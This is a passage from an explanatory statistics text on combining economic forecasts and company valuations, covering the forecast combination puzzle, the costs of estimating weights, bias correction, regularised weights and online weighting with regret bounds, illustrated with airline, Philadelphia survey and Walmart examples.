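Suppose every valuation is proportional to the same profit forecast, which has a standard error of 12 per cent, and each method adds an independent error of 16 per cent. One valuation then has a standard error of 20 per cent, since 12² + 16² = 20². Averaging valuations from three methods reduces the standard error to 15.1 per cent, from four to 14.4 per cent and from 24 to 12.4 per cent. Adding more methods cannot reduce it below 12 per cent, the correlation floor described earlier.

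Yoo, whom Yee cites, combined several comparables ratios for a large sample of companies and found that the combination did no better than the ratio based on forecast earnings alone. Baker and colleagues averaged four of their models, all trained on the same share prices, weighting each by the inverse of its squared error in testing. The average was not noticeably better than the best single model.

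An analyst with a limited budget should therefore spend it on improving the shared inputs before adding methods. In the example, a second, equally accurate and independent profit forecast would reduce the forecast error from 12 to 8.5 per cent. The average of three methods would then have a standard error of 12.5 per cent, about the same as that of 24 methods that all use one forecast.

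## Combining forecasts from a track record

A forecaster's errors can be measured when the outcome is published, and next quarter's unemployment figure, for example, comes out on a known day. Someone who repeatedly combines the same forecasters can therefore use their past errors to set the weights. A company valuer's errors mostly stay hidden because few companies are ever sold. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reports that about one in seven forecasting papers published in 2021 dealt with combining forecasts.

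### Weights from past errors

In 1969 J. M. Bates and Clive Granger compared two statistical methods for forecasting how many passenger miles airlines would fly in each month of 1953. One method had a mean squared error of 196 and the other 188, but the simple average of their forecasts had 150. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints the monthly errors.

Bates and Granger then proposed the covariance weights described earlier as the best weights, estimating the unknown variances and covariances from past errors. Because they doubted that a short record would show the correlation reliably, they also proposed ignoring the correlation and weighting each forecast by the inverse of its sum of squared errors. Other versions use only recent errors or give them more weight.

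In 1984 Granger and Ramu Ramanathan pointed out that an ordinary regression gives the same weights. If the outcome is $y = wf_1 + (1-w)f_2$ plus an error, subtracting $f_2$ from both sides gives

$$y - f_2 = w(f_1 - f_2) + \text{error}$$

The weight is then the slope of a line fitted to the past data, and $m$ forecasts require $m-1$ slopes. Granger and Ramanathan preferred a regression with a constant and weights that need not sum to one. The constant removes a steady bias, and the free weights can move forecasts that are too close to the middle further out, as extremising does. This regression estimates $m+1$ numbers from the same record.

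Wang and colleagues describe two studies from 1992 that tested regressions with weights restricted to zero or more. These regressions were at least as accurate as the simple average and more accurate than the other regressions.

### What a pool of forecasts can converge to

The ox already had a weight when the visitors at Plymouth guessed it, but next year's inflation doesn't exist yet. Write the outcome as

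$$y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\mu_t$ is the expected value given everything that could be known when the forecasters made their forecasts, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a shock that nobody could have foreseen. If each forecast is $\mu_t$ plus some noise of the forecaster's own, and the noise has covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a combination with weights $w$ that sum to one has a mean squared error of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + w'\Sigma w$. Pooling can shrink only the second term. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, prove that with $k$ independent forecasters the simple average's mean squared error is the shock variance plus a term of order $1/k$. The average converges to $\mu_t$, and the actual outcome still differs from it by the shock.

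As with forecasts of yes-or-no questions, forecasters' errors can be correlated even when they share no mistakes. If the shock has a variance of 4 and each forecaster's noise has a variance of 1, any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 4/5 = 0.8. The Philadelphia economists' errors behaved as if their correlation were about 0.8, so some of that correlation may come from the unpredictability of the economy rather than from shared mistakes.

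Laws of large numbers describe what happens as the number of estimates grows, but the theory of estimated weights usually fixes the number of forecasters, $m$, and lengthens the track record, $T$. As $T$ grows, the estimated weights approach the best weights for those $m$ forecasters, and the mean squared error approaches that of their best combination rather than $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, because $m$ stays fixed.

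### The forecast combination puzzle

For the airline data, the best weights in hindsight were 0.475 and 0.525. They would have reduced the mean squared error from 149.98 with a simple average to 149.87.

Nobody could have known those weights during 1953. Suppose an analyst starts in July and sets the weights each month from all the errors so far. From January to June the two methods' errors were highly correlated and the first method's were smaller, so the covariance weights for July are 1.26 and −0.26. In July the first method's forecast was 24 too high and the second's was 10 too low. The weighted forecast was therefore 33 too high, compared with 7 for the simple average. The table gives the results for the rest of the year.

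| Weights, July to December 1953 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Equal | 94 |
| Inverse of past squared errors, ignoring the correlation | 111 |
| Covariance weights from past errors | 270 |

July alone accounts for most of the difference, and six months is a very short record, but the ranking is typical. In 2004 James Stock and Mark Watson compared ways of combining forecasts of output growth in seven developed countries, and found that the simple average and other methods that adapted little to the data were among the most accurate. They used the term "forecast combination puzzle" for the repeated finding that simple combinations beat sophisticated ones.

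Spyros Makridakis's large forecasting competitions, held since the 1980s, are often cited as further evidence. In the first, with 1,001 data series, the simple average beat the individual methods. In the fourth, with 100,000 series, an equally weighted combination came third on the yearly series, and the median of four simple methods came sixth overall. According to Wang and colleagues, however, the runner-up combined nine methods with weights that depended on 42 features of each series, and it learned this relationship from the whole collection. Estimating weights can clearly improve forecasts when there are 100,000 series to learn from, and the puzzle is mainly about short records.

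Published comparisons may also make the simple average look better than it is. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, note that researchers usually remove poor forecasts before averaging, and that authors have little reason to highlight the simple average when it does badly. Some of its advantages are also tiny. Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis (2009) re-examined one of Stock and Watson's examples and concluded that the advantage had no practical significance.

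### What it costs to estimate weights

Smith and Wallis blamed the puzzle on errors in the estimated weights. They advised anyone who does estimate weights to ignore the covariances, as in the second row of the table. Claeskens and colleagues explain the damage by treating the weight as a random quantity. Its variance makes the pool less accurate, as mentioned earlier, and it can also add a bias. Write the combination of two unbiased forecasts as

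$$y_c = y_2 + w(y_1 - y_2)$$

With a fixed $w$ this is unbiased, because the difference $y_1-y_2$ averages zero. With an estimated $w$, the average of the product is the covariance of its two factors, so

$$E[y_c] = \mu + \operatorname{cov}(w,\, y_1-y_2)$$

The combination can therefore be biased even though neither forecast is, as with the surveys whose weights depended on their own results.

If the weight and the forecasts are jointly normal, the variance of the combination is

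$$V(\bar w) + \operatorname{var}(w)\operatorname{var}(y_1-y_2) + \operatorname{cov}(w,\,y_1-y_2)^2$$

where $V(\bar w)$ is the variance with the weight fixed at its average. Suppose the two forecasts of inflation typically differ by 1 percentage point (the standard deviation of $y_1-y_2$), the weight has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the two have a correlation of 0.5. The bias is then 0.1 points. The variance rises by 0.04 + 0.01, and the squared bias adds another 0.01 to the mean squared error. The simple average avoids all three costs because its weight never varies.

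When the weights come only from earlier periods, and errors in different periods are independent, the covariance is zero and the cost has a simple form. Let $s^2$ be the error variance of the best combination, including the shock. A regression slope estimated from $T$ periods has a variance of about $s^2/(T\operatorname{var}(y_1-y_2))$. Multiplying this by $\operatorname{var}(y_1-y_2)$ gives the added error variance, $s^2/T$. With $m$ forecasts there are $m-1$ slopes, and the cost is

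$$s^2\,\frac{m-1}{T}$$

Unforecastable shocks add the same amount to every variance and covariance, so they don't change which weights are best. But they do increase $s^2$, which makes the best weights harder to estimate.

For example, suppose two forecasters' noise has standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 points and a correlation of 0.5. The best weights, 0.68 and 0.32, reduce the pooled noise variance from 0.910 (with equal weights) to 0.871. Without shocks, estimated weights would beat the simple average after a record of 23 periods. With a shock variance of 2, this takes 74 periods, or more than 18 years of quarterly forecasts.

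Economies change over 18 years, so analysts often use only the latest 40 or so periods. The added error from estimating the weights then never falls below $s^2(m-1)/40$, just as a running estimate that keeps giving extra weight to the newest figure never converges.

Not everyone accepts that errors in the weights explain the puzzle. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Zischke and others, who find that in very long records the variability of a combination's performance comes entirely from estimating the underlying forecasting models, not the weights. This is compatible with the arithmetic above, since an added error proportional to $1/T$ vanishes in a long enough record, but it is weak evidence about a record of 40 quarters.

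### Why there is little to gain

A cost of a few per cent would not matter if good weights improved forecasts by 30 per cent. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, therefore studied how large the possible gain is. If $V_{\text{avg}}$ and $V_{\text{opt}}$ are the noise variances of the simple average and of the best combination, estimated weights are worth using only if

$$\frac{V_{\text{avg}} - V_{\text{opt}}}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + V_{\text{opt}}} > \frac{m-1}{T}$$

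With five forecasters and a record of 40 periods, the gain must exceed 4/40, or 10 per cent. In the two-forecaster example, the gain was 1.4 per cent.

Elliott and Liao studied forecasts of real GDP in the Philadelphia survey from 1968 to 2019. They found 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had all taken part in more than 40 of the same quarters. Estimated weights necessarily beat the average on the data used to estimate them, but on new data the average did better in about half of the groups. The same people appear in many of the groups, so this is much less evidence than 6,648 separate trials would be.

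The gain is small because the forecasters are alike. In pairs who had at least 40 quarters in common, the two forecasters usually had similar error variances, and their errors were always positively correlated, mostly strongly. To try to remove the shock from the errors, Elliott and Liao estimated $\mu_t$ with a simple model that predicts GDP from its own last value. The model's mistakes are included in every forecaster's measured error, so the correlations are probably overstated. Those mistakes are a less likely explanation for the similar variances.

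By the condition for the best weights given earlier, the simple average is exactly optimal whenever every forecaster's noise has the same covariance with the average noise. This holds when all variances and correlations are identical, and in many other cases. To study cases where it fails, Elliott and Liao drew random correlation patterns for equally accurate forecasters with no negative correlations and no negative best weights. In the great majority of the patterns, the best weights improved on the average by less than 5 per cent. With seven forecasters and 100 periods, nearly all the gains were smaller than the 6 per cent loss from estimating the weights. Even with 200 periods, 90 per cent of the gains were smaller than the loss from estimation.

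They also found the worst case for the simple average under these restrictions. Some forecasters have independent noise, and the others all report nearly the same value, the average of the independent forecasts plus extra noise. These near-copies add no information to the independent forecasts, but the simple average gives them most of the weight if there are enough of them. The best combination drops the near-copies and averages the rest.

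This suggested averaging the forecasts within every possible subset of forecasters and using the subset whose average did best in the past. The table gives the mean squared errors from the simulations, which used five forecasters, a record of 100 periods, and a variance of 1 for both the shock and each forecaster's noise.

| Pattern of errors | Best possible | Simple average | Estimated weights | Best past subset |
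|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent forecasters, three near-copies | 1.500 | 1.655 | 1.563 | 1.522 |
| Four independent forecasters, one redundant | 1.250 | 1.278 | 1.301 | 1.295 |
| Random correlations, best weights all positive | 1.463 | 1.487 | 1.525 | 1.513 |
| Random correlations, best weights may be negative | 1.404 | 1.532 | 1.463 | 1.519 |

Choosing a subset works very well when many of the forecasts are near-copies, but a user could probably spot those without a formula. In the second and third rows, the search picks the wrong subset often enough that the simple average does better. In the last row, regression weights clearly do best because negative weights can exploit the correlations. So the case for the simple average depends on negative weights rarely being useful for real forecasters' errors.

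### Correcting the average instead of the weights

Adding forecasters improves the simple average but makes estimated weights less accurate. With 41 forecasters and 100 periods, the formula implies that estimating the weights adds error equal to 40 per cent of the remaining error. With more forecasters than periods, the regression has no unique solution.

In 2009 the economists João Victor Issler and Luiz Renato Lima proposed using the record for something much easier. They assumed that forecaster $i$ reports

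$$f_{i,t} = \mu_t + k_i + u_{i,t}$$

where $k_i$ is a bias that stays the same over time and $u_{i,t}$ is noise. As the number of forecasters grows, the noise averages out and the simple average converges to $\mu_t + B$, where $B$ is the average bias of the population, which no number of forecasters can remove.

A track record can be used to estimate the bias $B$ and correct for it. In every past period, the average forecast minus the outcome equalled $B$, minus that period's shock, plus a little leftover noise. The shocks average zero over time, so the average of these differences converges to $B$ as the record grows. Subtracting that average from the next average forecast gives the bias-corrected average.

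Issler and Lima proved that if the record grows first and then the number of forecasters, the bias-corrected average converges in probability to $\mu_t$. It therefore achieves the smallest mean squared error any forecast could, and it requires estimating only one number instead of $m-1$. If the shock has a standard deviation of 1 point and the record covers 40 quarters, the estimated bias has a standard error of about 0.16 points, plus a little for the leftover noise. Subtracting the estimated bias helps on average if the true bias is larger than this standard error.

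The model requires constant biases, shocks that average zero over the record, and an average covariance between different forecasters' noise that goes to zero as forecasters are added. This last condition also decides whether a simple average of estimates of a fixed value converges. A mistake that all the forecasters share this year but not last year violates it, and neither more forecasters nor a longer record will help. The model also treats disagreement as noise. If forecasters disagree because each knows different facts, their average stays too close to the middle, and subtracting a constant doesn't fix that.

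### Errors that persist

Some shared errors last for several periods. In the airline data, the average of the two methods' forecasts was too high in every month from May to December. Liu and Vasnev calculated that its errors in successive months had a correlation of about 0.54, so each month's error helped predict the next. They corrected each average forecast by adding half of the previous month's error, which reduced the mean squared error from 150 to 103, a larger improvement than averaging had produced.

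They then tried the same correction on the Philadelphia survey's forecasts for the next quarter. With 2020 to 2022 left out, it reduced the typical error by 14 per cent for unemployment and by 15 per cent for both real GDP and industrial production. It didn't help with consumer price inflation. With those years included, it made the unemployment forecasts 16 per cent worse, because it carried each huge surprise into the next forecast.

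Unfortunately, these gains depend on information that arrives too late. When the economists forecast the next quarter, the current quarter isn't over, so nobody knows the latest error yet. Liu and Vasnev report two versions that a real user could apply:

| Adding half of | Unemployment | Real GDP | Industrial production | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latest error, not yet known | −14% | −15% | −15% | 0% |
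| An estimate of it from the economists' current-quarter forecasts | −5% | +5% | +4% | +2% |
| The latest error already published | +6% | +10% | +9% | +15% |

The figures are changes in the typical error, again without the pandemic years. Only the unemployment forecasts still improve, and only in the middle row. The idea is better suited to quantities that people can observe soon after each forecast, such as daily sales.

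Liu and Vasnev also applied the correction to the puzzle, using six regular forecasters of unemployment. From 2006 to 2019, the simple average had a mean squared error of 0.156 and regression weights had 0.161. Correcting for the last error reduced these to 0.080 and 0.092. Corrected regression weights therefore had a much lower error than the uncorrected average, but a higher one than the corrected average. The corrected figures also rely on an error that a real user wouldn't yet know.

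### Pulling weights towards safe values

A user can also let the record influence the weights without letting it dictate them. Statisticians call this regularisation: the weights pay a penalty for straying from some default. Su and colleagues choose weights that are zero or more, sum to one and, in the simplest of their six versions, minimise

$$\sum_i w_i^2(f_i - \bar f)^2 + \lambda\sum_i (w_i - s_i)^2$$

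Here $f_i$ is forecaster $i$'s current forecast, $\bar f$ is the average forecast, and $s_i$ is a weight based on forecaster $i$'s past errors. The first term reduces the weight on forecasts far from the others. The second pulls the weights towards the $s_i$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. The method uses the $\lambda$ that would have worked best in recent periods.

Su and colleagues tested the average of the six versions on forecasts of daily sales at Walmart from the fifth Makridakis competition. When they combined the forecasts of the best 5 to 50 teams, its errors were 2.3 to 6.2 per cent smaller than the simple average's. With 15 teams and 21 days of past forecasts, a regression with unrestricted weights had 2.7 times the error of the simple average. The test covered only one week of sales. The researchers also chose the teams by their final ranking, which already took that week into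 account, and this gave all the combination methods an advantage.

In the Philadelphia survey from 2000 to 2025, the same approach reduced the error by 4.1 per cent for GDP growth, 5.7 per cent for changes in unemployment and 2.5 per cent for inflation. Methods that used only past performance generally did worse than the simple average here, probably because forecasters join and leave the survey, so their records are short and patchy.

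Gains of this size are real but modest, and Su and colleagues' theory guarantees only that the method's error falls at the same rate as the simple average's when forecasters are independent. They also acknowledge that a forecaster who is far from the others may know something the others don't, yet the first term reduces that forecaster's weight unless a good record offsets it.

### Keeping up with the best forecaster

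The simple average, which all these comparisons treat as a safe fallback, can be a poor one. Suppose half of the variation in the outcome is predictable, and one forecaster has essentially the right model while another always predicts the long-run average. The simple average of the two gets only half of each predictable movement, so Qian and colleagues' formula implies a mean squared error 25 per cent higher than the good forecaster's, and a longer record doesn't reduce the gap.

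Qian and colleagues distinguish situations in which the sensible goal is to match the best single forecaster from those in which a combination can beat every forecaster. They quote results from Yuhong Yang showing that matching the best of $K$ forecasters over $T$ periods adds an error of order $\log K/T$, while finding the best weights adds an error of order $K\log(1+T/K)/T$ when the record is long compared with $K^2$. Ignoring constants, with 10 forecasters and 200 periods these are about 0.01 and 0.15. An analyst who uses a method designed for the second goal when only the first is achievable accepts the larger error for no benefit, which may explain some of the cases in which the simple average won.

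A simple form of online weighting, which updates the weights after every outcome, shows how to achieve the first goal. Suppose no forecast ever misses by more than $R$. Start with equal weights. After each outcome, multiply each forecaster's weight by $e^{-(\text{error})^2/(2R^2)}$, and rescale the weights to sum to one. Then, whatever happens,

$$\text{pool's total squared error} \le \text{best forecaster's total} + 2R^2\ln K$$

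The difference between the two totals is called the regret, so this is a regret bound. In the proof, the curve $e^{-x^2/(2R^2)}$ is concave (bends downwards) for errors between $-R$ and $R$, so the pool's factor in each period is at least the weighted average of the forecasters' factors. Multiplying these inequalities over all periods cancels the rescaling and turns the right-hand side into the plain average of $e^{-L_i/(2R^2)}$ over the $K$ forecasters, where $L_i$ is forecaster $i$'s total squared error. That average is at least $1/K$ times the best forecaster's term, and taking logarithms gives the result.

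With 10 forecasters who never miss by more than 3 points, the total regret is at most $18\ln 10 \approx 41$ squared points. That averages 0.41 per quarter over 100 quarters, which is a lot if the best forecaster's mean squared error is about 1, but only 0.04 per quarter over 1,000 quarters.

The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, even if forecasters are biased, copy each other or change their methods halfway through. But it doesn't limit how far the pool can be from the truth. If all ten forecasters are always 2 points too high, the pool will be too, and the bound will still hold. It also doesn't guarantee that the pool will beat the best forecaster, although a simple average of good forecasters often does over many questions.

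Qian and colleagues' remedy for the puzzle deals with this last problem by treating the simple average as another candidate forecast. In the example, adding it as an eleventh forecaster raises the cap on the regret from 41 to 43 squared points, and the cap then covers regret against the simple average as well as against the best individual. A user can add the bias-corrected average and the regression weights in the same way, and over a long record will do nearly as well as whichever candidate turns out best.

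### The two theories side by side

The formulas for the best weights are the same in the theory of pooling estimates and the theory of combining forecasts, but the theorems differ. Issler and Lima's average belongs to both theories because its guarantee requires many forecasters and a long record.

| | Pooling estimates of a fixed value | Combining forecasts with weights from a record |
|---|---|---|
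| Target | The true value θ | The outcome's expected value given what can be known, so the shock remains |
| What grows | The number of estimates | The length of the record, $T$, with $m$ forecasters |
| Main assumptions | No average bias, average covariance between errors going to zero, no estimate keeping a large weight | Biases and covariances that stay the same over time, and $T$ much larger than $m$ |
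| Guarantee | The pooled estimate converges to θ | The error approaches that of the best fixed weights for these forecasters; with online weighting, a cap on the loss relative to the best single forecaster |
| Usual failure | An error that everyone shares, which the spread of the estimates doesn't reveal | Weights that fit the noise in a short record, or a record that no longer resembles the present |
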